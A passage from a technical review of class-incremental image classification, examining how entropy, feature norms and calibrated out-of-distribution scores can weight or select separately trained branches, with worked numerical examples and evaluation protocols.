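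Feature norm can supply the weights in the same way. The simplest version divides each branch's norm by the sum of all the norms. A more careful version first divides each norm by m_k, the branch's usual norm for images of its own classes. One can also multiply the two signals:

s_k = exp(−H_k / T) × ‖f_k‖ / m_k

w_k = s_k / Σ_j s_j

Gupta and colleagues use similar products. Two of the four scores they compare for choosing the group multiply the branch's softmax or energy score by a term derived from the Mahalanobis distance.

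Whatever the weighting rule, the final score of a class is its branch's weight times its probability within that branch. If the branches share no classes, the classifier averages no scores across branches and predicts the class with the highest score.

If every branch has two classes, the branch with the highest probability also gets the highest weight, so weighting by raw entropy can't correct any case in which a wrong branch is more confident than the right one.

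It is also unclear whether weighting several branches is better than choosing one. If an image's group is known for certain, only that group's class list is relevant, so the other branches can add only wrong classes. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tried combining the few heads that gave the lowest scores to an extra "unknown" class, and concluded that the additional heads tended to add noise.

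### Weighting the duck

Suppose the two-branch system from earlier receives a photograph of a duck. The numbers here are invented. Branch A (cat, dog) has logits of 6 and 1, so it gives cat a probability of 99.3%. Branch B (duck, frog) has logits of 3 and 1, so it gives duck 88.1%. The entropy is 0.040 nats for branch A and 0.365 nats for branch B.

With T = 1, exp(−H) is 0.961 for branch A and 0.694 for branch B. Dividing each value by their sum gives weights of 0.58 and 0.42. Cat scores 0.58 × 0.993 = 0.58 and duck scores 0.42 × 0.881 = 0.37, so the system predicts "cat".

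The weights can also take the feature norms into account. Branch A's norm is 12, compared with a usual 30 for cats and dogs, so its relative norm is 0.4. Branch B's norm is 9, compared with a usual 10, so its relative norm is 0.9. The products are 0.961 × 0.4 = 0.384 and 0.694 × 0.9 = 0.625, which give weights of 0.38 and 0.62. Duck now has the highest score, 0.55 to 0.38.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Cat | Duck |
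|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| exp(−H) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Raw norm | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Relative norm | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| exp(−H) × raw norm | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| exp(−H) × relative norm | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

With raw norms the error returns, because branch A's norm of 12 is larger than 9, even though 12 is very low for that branch. The relative norm works better alone than in the product, since entropy favours the wrong branch here. If the temperature T falls below about 0.47, the entropy term outweighs the norm and the product rule also gives "cat".

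### Putting the branches on a common scale

The example depends on knowing each branch's usual outputs. Kim and colleagues point out that a system can choose the wrong class even if every branch's detector is perfect, because the branches' outputs may differ in size. Suppose branch A's highest logit is 20 for its own classes and 8 for everything else, while branch B's is 6 for its own classes and 1 for everything else. Each branch can separate its own images perfectly with a suitable threshold. But a duck, which belongs to branch B, produces 8 in branch A and 6 in branch B, so picking the highest logit selects A. Subtracting each branch's usual value for its own classes gives −12 for A and 0 for B, so the system correctly selects B.

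Their remedy multiplies each branch's logits by one constant and adds another. They choose the constants by minimizing cross-entropy on a small set of saved images from all the groups. In their tests, this raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 6 percentage points. But it needs labelled images from every group in one place, which federated owners may be unable to provide.

Softmax doesn't remove the problem. In PASS, one of the class-incremental methods that Kim and colleagues tested, the logits for the first group were further apart than those for later groups. The first group therefore had the most confident predictions after softmax, and the system assigned test images to it. Kim and colleagues compensated with a higher temperature for the first group and lower ones for the rest.

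Scales can also diverge during training. In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) studied networks with a single output layer that grows as new groups arrive. In one network trained on CIFAR-10 in five groups, the average energy score of images from the first group fell from about 18 to 6 as the network learned the others. Unfamiliar images scored between 6 and 8, so the score no longer distinguished them from the first group's images, which the network still classified well.

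ElAraby and colleagues compute a separate energy score for each group and standardize it using saved images from that group:

standardized energy = (energy − group's median) / group's spread

The spread is the median distance from the median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values than the standard deviation. The method also converts the results to the units of the newest group, which doesn't change their order. Suppose an old group has a median of 6 and a spread of 1, and a new one has a median of 18 and a spread of 3. An image that scores 6 for the old group and 12 for the new one looks more like the new group on the raw scores. After standardizing, the scores are 0 and −2, so the old group fits better.

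Subtracting the median was essential. Dividing by the spread alone lowered average AUROC by 3.6 points compared with the raw energy score, while the full method raised it by 3.1. Branches with fixed weights avoid this drift, but separately trained branches may have different scales from the start.

The same approach works for entropy. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *BPE*, describe each model by the mean and standard deviation of its negative entropy. They measure these on training data with random noise added, to imitate the less familiar inputs the model will meet in use. For a new input, they calculate how many standard deviations the model's confidence lies above or below its own average. If that number is z_k, the weight is

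w_k = exp(λ z_k) / Σ_j exp(λ z_j)

where λ controls how strongly the weights differ. They limit z_k to between −5 and 5, since a model whose entropy hardly varies could otherwise get an extreme value.

This could correct the duck example without using the norm. Suppose branch A's entropy averages 0.02 on its own classes, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and branch B's averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The duck's entropies of 0.040 and 0.365 then give z = −1.0 for A and −0.33 for B. Branch A is more confident than branch B, but less confident than usual. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.34 and 0.66, and duck has the higher score, 0.58 to 0.34.

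The correction can also give too high a score to a branch whose own classes are hard to tell apart. Such a branch usually has high entropy, so even moderate confidence about an unfamiliar image stands out. For example, a branch with a mean entropy of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would get z = +2 for an unfamiliar image with an entropy of 0.40. Liu and Zhang tested their method on models with the same classes, so their results don't show how often this happens when branches have different classes.

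There is also no single correct way to put two branches on a common scale. In the duck example, dividing by the usual norm favours branch B. But suppose branch A's norms have a standard deviation of 15, while branch B's have a standard deviation of 0.5. A norm of 12 is then 1.2 standard deviations below average for A, and a norm of 9 is 2 below average for B, so standardizing favours A. Such differences in spread do occur, for example between Müller and Hein's two vision transformers.

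A third option is to use quantiles, by computing the share of a branch's own images that have a smaller norm than the new image. This doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution, but 50 spare images are too few to estimate the lowest 1% of a branch's norms precisely.

None of these methods corrects a reversed signal. When unfamiliar images have larger feature norms than familiar ones, dividing an image's norm by the branch's usual norm gives the branch extra weight for images it hasn't learned to classify.

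### A temperature for each branch

Another option is to adjust each branch's confidence before comparing them. Temperature scaling, which LogitNorm's probabilities needed, divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out images so that confidence matches accuracy. Serra and Buettner (2025) found in *DATS* that one constant isn't enough for a network that learns classes one group at a time. The network was much more confident on the newest group than on older ones, and the best temperature varied between groups.

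DATS sets a temperature for each class c:

T_c = T_base + w_c × d_c

Here d_c measures how far the class's average feature vector lies from the nearest class in the newest group. The method learns T_base and w_c from held-out images of all the groups.

On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 30.8 percentage points without correction, 12.2 with a single temperature fitted to all groups, and 8.8 with DATS. The single temperature widened the gap on the newest group by 7.7 points, while DATS narrowed it by 2.3. On Tiny ImageNet, another method with a single temperature had a slightly lower average gap than DATS (10.5 against 11.8), but it widened the gap on the newest group by 16.8 points.

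DATS can't be applied directly to single images, because it chooses one temperature for a whole test set. It assigns each image to the nearest class average, selects classes from most to least common until they cover at least 60% of the images, and averages their distances. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that this may work less well when the incoming data change quickly. No single temperature would suit every image in a mixed stream of cats, ducks and frogs.

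A more basic limitation for isolated branches is that a temperature fitted on cats and dogs corrects branch A's confidence on cats and dogs but may leave its confidence on ducks too high. In the duck example, a temperature of 2 for branch A lowers cat from 99% to 92%, which still beats branch B's 88% for duck. A temperature of 3 would lower cat to 84% and correct the answer, but there would be no way to tell from branch A's own data that 3 was needed.

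### Combining several scores within one classifier

Three methods from 2026 show how to combine signals with different units. Each combines scores within one system, and none was tested on branches with different classes.

The simplest method comes from *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026), which splits the feature vector into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class and a residual at right angles to it. The residuals of images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction, so the cosine between a new image's residual and the class's average residual indicates whether the image belongs to that class. *CORE* combines this cosine with the energy score. Energy typically lies between 5 and 30, while a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so energy would dominate if they were added directly. *CORE* therefore standardizes each score by its mean and standard deviation on training images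 before adding them.

CORE had an average AUROC of 0.849 across five combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.806 for energy alone. It used only about 13 images per class to set up the scores for ImageNet, so it might suit a branch with little data.

*TriScore* varies the weights from image to image. It combines an energy score, a measure of how close the prediction is to changing, and a measure of how much the prediction does change when the image is flipped or cropped. It standardizes the three scores so that high values mean unfamiliar, and compares each with a high quantile of its values on familiar images (the 90th percentile for energy, the 70th for the others). The weight of a score depends on its excess r_j above that quantile:

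w_j = exp(r_j / 0.6) / Σ_i exp(r_i / 0.6)

Suppose the branches' standardized scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first exceeds its quantile, by 0.7. The first branch gets a weight of 0.62, and the other two get 0.19 each. The combined score is 1.37, compared with 0.90 for a simple average. These variable weights helped little on ordinary unfamiliar images. The method's main advantage was on images altered to fool the classifier.

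Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, look for defects in factory products with five detectors. They divide each detector's score by its 99th percentile on normal images, so that a value of 1 means the same for all five. They then combine the results with a p-norm:

S = (ŝ₁^p + … + ŝ₅^p)^(1/p), with p = 6

A p-norm with a high power gives more weight to the largest scores. The average is 0.78 when one detector gives 1.5 and the other four give 0.6, but 0.80 when all five give 0.8, even though none of them has detected anything unusual. The p-norm ranks the first case higher, at 1.50 versus 1.05.

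The scaling steps in these methods should carry over to branches, but the rules for combining the scores should not. *TriScore* gives the most weight to the most abnormal score, while a system choosing a branch should favour the one for which the image looks most normal. The p-norm flags an image if any detector scores it as abnormal. In a system with ten branches that share no classes, an image from a known class is unfamiliar to nine of them, so this rule would reject almost every image. An image should count as unknown only if it looks unfamiliar to every branch.

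### Why weights can't reject an unknown class

The weights always sum to 1, so they have the weakness described earlier for divided detector scores. Suppose a horse produces the same entropies as the duck, but relative norms of 0.2 and 0.45 instead of 0.4 and 0.9. Both products are halved, but the weights are still 0.38 and 0.62, and the system still outputs "duck" with a score of 0.55.

Theorem 2 doesn't help here. It allows the group probabilities to serve as detectors, but with two branches, one of those probabilities must be at least 0.5. That branch's detector therefore has a loss of at least 0.69 nats on a horse, however well the system chooses between cats and ducks.

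A low final score doesn't reliably indicate an unseen class either. A clear photograph of a duck can get a low score because branch A competes with branch B. A horse can get a high score if it slightly matches the features branch B has learned and doesn't match branch A's at all.

The largest undivided product is 0.62 for the duck and 0.31 for the horse, so a threshold between these values would accept the duck and reject the horse. ElAraby and colleagues similarly use the highest standardized energy over all the groups as the score for rejecting unknown classes. The norm is important in small branches because exp(−H) alone stays between 0.5 and 1 for a two-class branch at T = 1, which leaves a narrow range for setting a threshold.

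The threshold can be set using only familiar images. *TriScore* suggests using the 95th percentile of its unfamiliarity score on held-out familiar images, which wrongly rejects about 5% of familiar images. A system of branches could likewise run held-out images from all the groups through every branch and set the threshold from each image's best score.

If the owners can't pool their images, each branch can have its own threshold, and the system can reject an image when no branch accepts it. The system then wrongly accepts more unknown images as the number of branches grows. If each of ten branches wrongly accepted 10% of unknown images, and these errors were independent, the system would accept 65% of them. Keeping the total to 10% would require an error rate of about 1% per branch. Branches on a shared network probably make many of the same mistakes, so the total would be lower than 65%.

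## How should such weighting be tested?

A system of weighted branches can get a photograph of a duck wrong in several ways. Branch A may outvote branch B, branch B may win but predict "frog", or the system may reject the photograph as unknown. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these errors, so a useful test needs four measurements.

| Measurement | Test images | Example |
|---|---|---|
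| Detection by each branch | The branch's own classes and other-branch classes | Does branch B give ducks and frogs higher scores than cats and dogs? |
| Choice of branch | Known classes | Does branch B win when the image shows a duck? |
| Final accuracy | Known classes | Does the system answer "duck"? |
| Rejection | Known and unknown classes | Does the system accept ducks and reject horses? |

If the branches share no classes, the final answer is correct only when the right branch wins and also picks the right class. Readers can therefore estimate how often the right branch won, even when a study doesn't report it. Kim and colleagues tested SupSup, a method with separate parameters for each group, on CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten classes. It classified 87.9% of images correctly when given the group and 44.6% when not. The right branch therefore won for at least 44.6% of images, and for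 at most 56.7%, because the only other images it could have won are the 12.1% that were misclassified even when the group was given.

With twenty groups of five classes, the two accuracies were 91.6% and 34.7%, so the system chose the right branch for between 34.7% and 43.1% of images. It had become worse at choosing among the branches, even though they had become better at classifying their own classes.

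A more accurate method can also be worse at rejection. Kim, Ke and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay*, compared several class-incremental methods in five tests. DER++ had a higher average accuracy than HAT (66.9% against 62.7%) but was worse at detecting classes that neither had learned yet (AUROC 0.709 against 0.736).

### Good detectors can still choose badly

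Choosing a branch requires comparing the scores that different branches give to the same image. A branch's AUROC doesn't test this, because it is computed from that branch's scores on different images. Even if all the branches use the same scale, the right branch has to score better than all the wrong ones at once.

Suppose there are ten branches, and the right one beats any particular wrong one 95% of the time. Suppose also that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The wrong branches' scores have a mean of 0 and the right branch's score has a mean of d. The difference between the right score and one wrong score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

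Φ(d / √2) = 0.95

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives d / √2 = 1.645, so d = 2.326.

If the right branch's score is s, each wrong score is lower with probability Φ(s), and all nine are lower with probability Φ(s)⁹:

| Right branch's score | Chance of beating one wrong branch | Chance of beating all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (two standard deviations below its mean) | 0.628 | 0.015 |
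| 1.33 (one below) | 0.908 | 0.418 |
| 2.33 (its mean) | 0.990 | 0.913 |
| 3.33 (one above) | 0.9996 | 0.996 |

Averaging over all possible values of s, weighted by their probability density φ(s − 2.326), gives

P(right branch wins) = ∫ φ(s − 2.326) Φ(s)⁹ ds ≈ 0.767

If the right branch outscores any given wrong branch 95% of the time, it outscores all nine only about 77% of the time. The product 0.95⁹ is 63%, which is too low because all nine comparisons use the same right-branch score. When that score is high, it tends to exceed all nine wrong-branch scores. With 19 wrong branches, the right branch scores highest about 67% of the time. It does so more often if the wrong branches' scores tend to rise and fall together, up to 95% if those scores are always identical.

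Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. They combined HAT, which protects the parameters used by earlier groups, with CSI, which trains branches to detect unfamiliar images. Splitting CIFAR-100 into twenty groups instead of ten raised the average AUROC from 0.845 to 0.865 but lowered final accuracy from 63.3% to 54.6%. Competition from the additional branches probably explains much of the drop, though each branch also had fewer classes to learn from.

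Accuracy can also improve without a change in AUROC. Kim and colleagues' rescaling of the logits leaves each branch's AUROC unchanged, but it raised accuracy from 54.6% to 58.0% in the test with twenty groups.

### What to compare the weights with

The simplest comparison is with equal weights. If the branches share no classes, this means picking the class with the highest probability in any branch. A test should also include the maximum logit, which needs no extra computation and keeps some of the information in the feature norm. On CIFAR-10 split into five groups, HyperNet's entropy-based choice of group gave 49.3% accuracy, while picking the maximum logit gave 53.4%.

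Comparing a fixed formula with a learned gate, a small model trained to choose the branch from the same signals, gives an idea of how much information the formula leaves unused. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues tried something similar for detecting unfamiliar images. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 19 measures that included the length of the feature vector. With a classifier of plant and animal species and a threshold that rejected 1% of familiar images, the combination detected 83.3% of unfamiliar images, up from 54.3%. But the random forest had learned from examples of unfamiliar images. A gate would similarly need images from every branch, so a fixed formula may still be better where no one can pool them.

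An oracle that always knows the right branch gives the upper limit for any weighting rule. On CIFAR-10 split into five groups, HAT reached 96.7% with an oracle and 62.7% with the maximum logit. Better weights could therefore add at most 34 points, and a rule that reached 79.7% would close half the gap.

A test should run the same trained branches with neither signal, with entropy alone, with feature norm alone and with both, to separate the two signals' contributions. The temperature should be tuned separately for each version, since a value chosen for the product may not suit entropy alone. Comparing raw and relative norms would show how much of any gain comes from putting the branches on a common scale. These comparisons need branches with more than two classes, because raw entropy weights can't change the answer when there are only two.

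The settings should be chosen using ID data, and the evaluation should state whose data were used. A federated owner may have only its own images, while a designer with images from every branch can choose the temperature that gives the best overall accuracy. Neither should tune the system on the unknown classes used to test it. Wang and colleagues found that ReAct, a detector that clips large activations, needed a different cutoff for each unfamiliar dataset. Krumpl and colleagues tuned detectors on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, which treats the detectors equally but uses information that a deployed system may lack. An evaluator could instead leave some known classes out of training and treat them as unknown during tuning.

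The choice of classes also affects the result. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of standard tests, averages the results for handwritten digits over five splits into known and unknown classes. Class-incremental tests need similar repetition. In Kim, Ke and Liu's CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC of their method, MORE, had a standard deviation of 0.088 over five runs with random class orders, which is larger than many differences between methods.

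### Does a more accurate classifier detect more unknown classes?

A new weighting rule can look better than an old one only because its branches are better trained. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) improved the training of an ordinary classifier on Tiny ImageNet by training it longer, varying the image alterations more and softening the labels. The AUROC of its largest softmax probability rose from a previously reported 0.577 to 0.827. The best specialized method they compared it with had a published AUROC of 0.793.

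They also found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for unknown ones, across three methods and five small benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet, so the correlation may be partly due to some datasets being easier on both measures. Across different types of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones.

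Later studies found that the relationship doesn't always hold. Wang and colleagues found a positive correlation on small datasets but a negative one on large ones. In Krumpl and colleagues' networks, where detection first rose with accuracy and then declined, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.08.

Krumpl and colleagues' results also suggest why accuracy and detection can rise together. The largest softmax probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes can therefore score better on detection even if its scores for unfamiliar images stay the same. Predictive entropy ranks images almost the same way, so its detection results probably depend on accuracy too. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers, had an AUROC of 0.897 in both cases. Reporting the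 two groups of known images separately would show whether a signal detects unfamiliar classes or mostly the branch's own mistakes.

Vaze and colleagues also introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which tests detection of new classes rather than changes in image style. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a vision system has learned to recognize cars in daylight, so a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. For ImageNet, the benchmark selects unknown classes by their distance from the known ones in a tree of categories. For birds, it uses labelled features such as bill shape and colour.

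The similarity of the unknown classes to the known ones affected detection much more than their number did. On ImageNet, AUROC was five to six points lower on the harder set of unknown classes than on the easier set, while raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. For birds, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on the easier classes and 0.793 on the harder ones. A test of branch weighting should therefore vary both the number of branches and how closely their classes resemble one another.

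### Curves that combine accuracy and rejection

AUROC doesn't reveal whether the system gives an accepted duck the right name. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, addresses this with two quantities at each threshold θ:

- the correct classification rate, the share of known images that the system classifies correctly with a score above θ
- the false positive rate, the share of unknown images that it accepts as any known class

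Suppose a system is tested on ten known and ten unknown images. At a high threshold, it accepts and correctly classifies five known images and accepts one unknown image, giving rates of 50% and 10%. At a lower threshold, it might correctly classify seven known images and accept four unknown ones, giving 70% and 40%. With no threshold, it accepts everything, and the correct classification rate equals its ordinary accuracy, say 80%. The curve joins these points. For weighted branches, the threshold θ should apply to the undivided score.

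The curve is most informative where the system accepts few unknown images. Dhamija and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on two kinds of unknown images:

| Unknown images accepted | Known images correct (unknown: house numbers) | Known images correct (unknown: CIFAR-100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| 1% | 46.0% | 23.4% |
| 0.1% | 29.5% | 7.1% |

OSCR can also reverse a ranking based on AUROC. On the easier ImageNet classes, Vaze and colleagues found that ARPL+ had a slightly higher AUROC than the maximum logit (0.793 against 0.787), but a slightly less accurate classifier and a smaller area under the OSCR curve (0.663 against 0.670).

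An accuracy-against-rejection curve instead shows how accuracy changes as the system rejects more images. Its shape depends on the share of images that are unknown. Suppose a system classifies 80% of known images correctly, and every accepted unknown image counts as an error. If 60% of the images are unknown, accuracy starts at 32%, and perfect rejection would raise it to 80% after removing 60% of the images. If only 20% are unknown, accuracy starts at 64% and would reach 80% after removing 20%. The curve is useful for planning when the expected mix is known, but curves from different mixes are hard to compare. OSCR avoids this problem by calculating one rate over known images and the other over unknown images.

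Dhamija and colleagues criticize a related curve that plots accuracy against the confidence threshold. Squaring every score changes this curve, even though the system ranks the images as before. Neither OSCR nor a curve based on the share of images rejected has this flaw.

### The BUILD protocol

Gupta and colleagues designed one of the more complete tests of a system with several heads. Their method, BUILD, trains each head and its adapters only on that head's classes and stores no old images. It then uses OOD scores to choose a head. They tested it on CIFAR-10 split into five groups, CIFAR-100 split into ten or twenty, and Tiny ImageNet split into five or ten.

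After each group, the protocol runs two kinds of test. The closed-world test uses only classes the system has learned. It measures final accuracy and forgetting, which is the drop in accuracy on a group from when the system first learned it to the end of training. Kim, Ke and Liu point out that accuracy can also drop because the system has more classes to choose from. BUILD leaves its old heads and adapters unchanged, so its "forgetting" should come mainly from images of old classes being assigned to newer heads.

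The open-world test adds the classes not yet learned and measures how well the system separates them from the known ones. The share of test images from known classes rises as training proceeds, from 20% after the first group to 80% after the fourth on CIFAR-10. There is no such test after the fifth group, because no unknown classes remain.

Gupta and colleagues average AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve over these stages. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of known to unknown images, though the task itself changes as the system learns more classes. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on that proportion. Precision is the share of accepted images that are known, and recall is the share of known images that are accepted. Random scores would give an area of about 0.2 after the first group and 0.8 after the fourth, so a higher value at a later stage doesn't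 necessarily mean better detection. Li and Shelhamer also vary the proportion of unknown images in their tests of networks that adapt in use.

BUILD's terms for these tests can mislead. Gupta and colleagues call classes that another branch has learned "near OOD" and classes that no branch has learned "far OOD". In other work, such as Krumpl and colleagues' study, "near" and "far" describe how much the unfamiliar images resemble the known ones. The CIFAR-10 test keeps the dataset's original class order, so automobiles are in the first group and trucks in the last. Trucks therefore count as "far OOD" until the last group is learned, even though they look more like automobiles than most other classes do.

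The protocol compares 16 combinations of scores and detectors on the same trained heads, using settings recommended in earlier papers. One of the scores, the largest softmax probability, is equivalent to equal weights. Testing weighting by entropy and feature norm would require adding those two signals, an oracle and a count of how often the right head gets the largest weight.

### Classes seen in pretraining

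The shared network in BUILD comes from Kim, Ke and Liu, who trained it on ImageNet before adding any heads. Before training, they removed 389 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes because these were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Otherwise the network could have learned to recognize a supposedly unknown class before the test, a problem known as leakage.

Vaze and colleagues found that one vision transformer detected unknown ImageNet classes better than expected from its accuracy, probably because its pretraining had included some of those classes. For their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, they started from a network trained without labels on photographs of places, rather than one pretrained on ImageNet.

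Pretraining has a large effect even without the overlapping classes. Pretraining on the remaining 611 classes raised DER++'s average accuracy from 46.9% to 66.9% and PASS's from 32.4% to 68.3%. A comparison between weighting rules is therefore fair only if all the branches start from the same pretrained network.

Removing the overlapping classes can't guarantee that the network has never seen an unknown object, because many ImageNet photographs contain more than one kind of object. It also makes the test stricter than some real uses, where the pretrained network may well have seen the class that a branch lacks. Running the test with and without the overlapping classes would show how much the signals depend on that earlier exposure.

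## Does choosing or weighting branches by these signals work?

Choosing the branch with the lowest entropy works well in some recent systems where every branch can give a probability to every known class. Results are more mixed when each branch has outputs only for its own classes. In that case, confidence works best when the system combines it with information from the feature vector.

### Keeping the adapter with the lowest entropy

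*Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (Wang, Zhou and Ye, 2025) introduced TUNA, which adds one adapter to a frozen vision transformer for each group of classes. TUNA runs each new image through the network once per adapter and keeps the adapter whose prediction has the lowest entropy.

Before building the full system, they ran a pilot study on two difficult image collections with 200 classes each. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects. They split each collection into ten groups, trained an adapter for each group, and measured each adapter's entropy and accuracy. Predictions with lower entropy were more often correct.

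This is encouraging but doesn't quite show that the rule picks the right adapter. Suppose an easy photograph has an entropy of about 0.1 with all ten adapters and a hard one about 2. Low entropy would then go with high accuracy even if the differences in entropy between adapters on the same photograph were unrelated to accuracy. A more direct test would count how often the adapter with the lowest entropy belongs to the photograph's own group.

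The full system did well against methods that, like TUNA, store no old images:

| Dataset | Groups | TUNA: final accuracy | Best rival: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 groups of 5 classes | 90.74% | 90.62% (RanPAC) |
| ImageNet-R | 10 groups of 20 | 79.42% | 78.85% (SSIAT) |
| ImageNet-A | 10 groups of 20 | 64.78% | 62.23% (SSIAT) |
| ObjectNet | 10 groups of 20 | 66.32% | 63.62% (MOS) |

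The comparison uses a single random class order, so the leads on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R are too small to mean much. The leads on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are larger, but entropy is only partly responsible for them, because TUNA also uses a "universal" adapter, made by merging the others. For each weight, TUNA adds up the adapters' values and keeps the largest value that has the same sign as the sum. For example, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 have a positive sum, so the universal adapter gets 0.5. TUNA adds this adapter's class scores to those of the adapter it selected by entropy, and predicts the class with the highest total.

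Wang and colleagues ran an ablation on ImageNet-A, adding the parts of their system one at a time, which gives some idea of what each contributes. They started by running all the adapters and picking the maximum logit. Accuracy improved when they selected the adapter by entropy instead, again when they added a training penalty that makes each adapter's weights differ from those of earlier ones, and again when they added the universal adapter. In a separate comparison, combining the entropy-selected adapter with the universal adapter did better than using either alone. They published both comparisons as curves without numerical values, so it's hard to say how many points entropy contributed or whether it would have beaten SSIAT by itself. But beating the maximum logit is a real success, since that baseline takes no more computation.

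TUNA's adapters also share one output layer, unlike isolated branches, and the entropy covers all the classes learned so far. If the cat-and-dog adapter processes a duck, the output can still be "duck", whereas branch A has no such output. TUNA also saves the mean and variance of each class's features and replays them when it trains the output layer on later groups, which helps that layer separate old classes from new ones. Because every adapter has the same class list, the maximum entropy is the same for all of them, and no adapter gets an advantage from a shorter list.

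### Calibrating the features before comparing entropies

Tan, Ma and colleagues use the same selection rule in *Representation Calibration and Uncertainty Guidance for Class-Incremental Learning* (December 2025). They started from CLIP, a pair of networks that matches images with written descriptions, and trained a separate set of adapters for each group of classes. They then noticed the familiar problem that an image processed with the wrong group's adapters could match one of that group's class names unexpectedly well.

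To reduce such false matches, the method adds a small shared module, a mixture of projectors, that adjusts the features from every adapter. Training the module requires examples of all the classes, but the method stores no old images, so it saves the mean and covariance of each class's features. It then draws 256 artificial feature vectors per class from the matching normal distribution and trains the module to classify them. At test time, it computes one adjusted feature vector per set of adapters, compares each vector with the names of all the classes, and keeps the one whose prediction has the lowest entropy.

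The artificial features for each class represent only what its own group's adapters would produce. The module never trains on a duck's features from the cat-and-dog adapters. So the method still depends on such unfamiliar features leading to higher entropy, even though its training covers every class.

With ten groups, the parts of the system contributed as follows. The ImageNet-R figures are accuracies averaged over classes:

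| System | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 63.77% | 72.80% |
| Adapters only | 70.53% | 78.06% |
| Projectors only | 76.18% | 79.68% |
| Adapters and projectors, selected by entropy | 82.52% | 83.58% |

The projectors clearly matter, but the table doesn't isolate the contribution of entropy. To test that, Tan and colleagues made the final choice using entropy, the highest probability or the energy score, and entropy did best on both datasets. Entropy and the highest probability give nearly identical results in ordinary detection tests, but here every branch's list has 100 or 200 classes, so the spread of the remaining probability may be more informative.

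The energy score did worst for a reason specific to CLIP, whose scores are cosine similarities and so lie between −1 and 1. The energy score is 4.806 when 99 classes have a similarity of 0.2 and one has 0.3, and 4.805 when all 100 have 0.2. A clear match and no match therefore get almost the same energy score unless the system first multiplies the similarities by a large constant.

The final accuracies were only one to two points higher than those of Lang-CL, an earlier method that also runs every group's adapters but picks the class with the highest similarity. Lang-CL reached 81.49% on CIFAR-100 and 81.77% on ImageNet-R. The difference includes the effect of the projectors.

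Selecting by entropy also takes time. Computing the entropy requires little computation, but the system must run every branch before it can choose one, even if it would otherwise need only one. On ImageNet-R, the time per image rose from 2.67 milliseconds with one group to 20.80 with ten, or 10.17 when the branches ran in parallel.

### Discarding branches that point elsewhere

*MoTE* (Li, Wu and Ji, 2025) weights adapters without using entropy. It represents each class by a prototype, which is the average feature vector computed with the adapter for that class's group. For a new image, MoTE compares each adapter's feature vector with the prototypes of all the classes and discards the adapter if the best match is a class from another group. For example, it discards the cat-and-dog adapter if that adapter's feature vector is most similar to the duck prototype.

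If several adapters remain, MoTE combines their feature vectors using weights based on similarity. Let z₁ be an adapter's highest similarity and z₂ its second highest. The weight is

w = z₁ + γ (z₁ − z₂) / z₁

Li and colleagues set γ = z₁, which simplifies the weight to 2z₁ − z₂. An adapter with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 gets a weight of 1.1, and one with 0.7 and 0.65 gets 0.75. The weight therefore increases with both the highest similarity and its lead over the second, and low entropy roughly indicates a clear lead.

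They tested the steps separately, using the same pretrained network as TUNA. CUB is a collection of bird photographs, and VTAB combines several very different image datasets:

| Final accuracy | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | VTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all adapters | 87.69% | 82.45% | 53.51% | 73.47% | 76.15% |
| Discarding only | 88.18% | 84.88% | 56.09% | 74.15% | 81.09% |
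| Discarding and weighting | 88.92% | 86.77% | 57.93% | 76.28% | 85.22% |

Discarding branches and weighting them both helped on every dataset, with the largest gain on VTAB, whose groups probably differ most. Weighting added between 0.7 and 4.1 points. These comparisons are more informative than comparing whole methods because they change only how the system combines its branches.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the predicted class belonged to the right group. On CIFAR-100, the full system chose the right group for 89.43% of images and the right class for 88.92%, so about 95% of its errors came from choosing the wrong group. On ImageNet-A, the figures were 61.23% and 57.93%. Since wrong groups caused most of the errors on both datasets, better weights could still help considerably.

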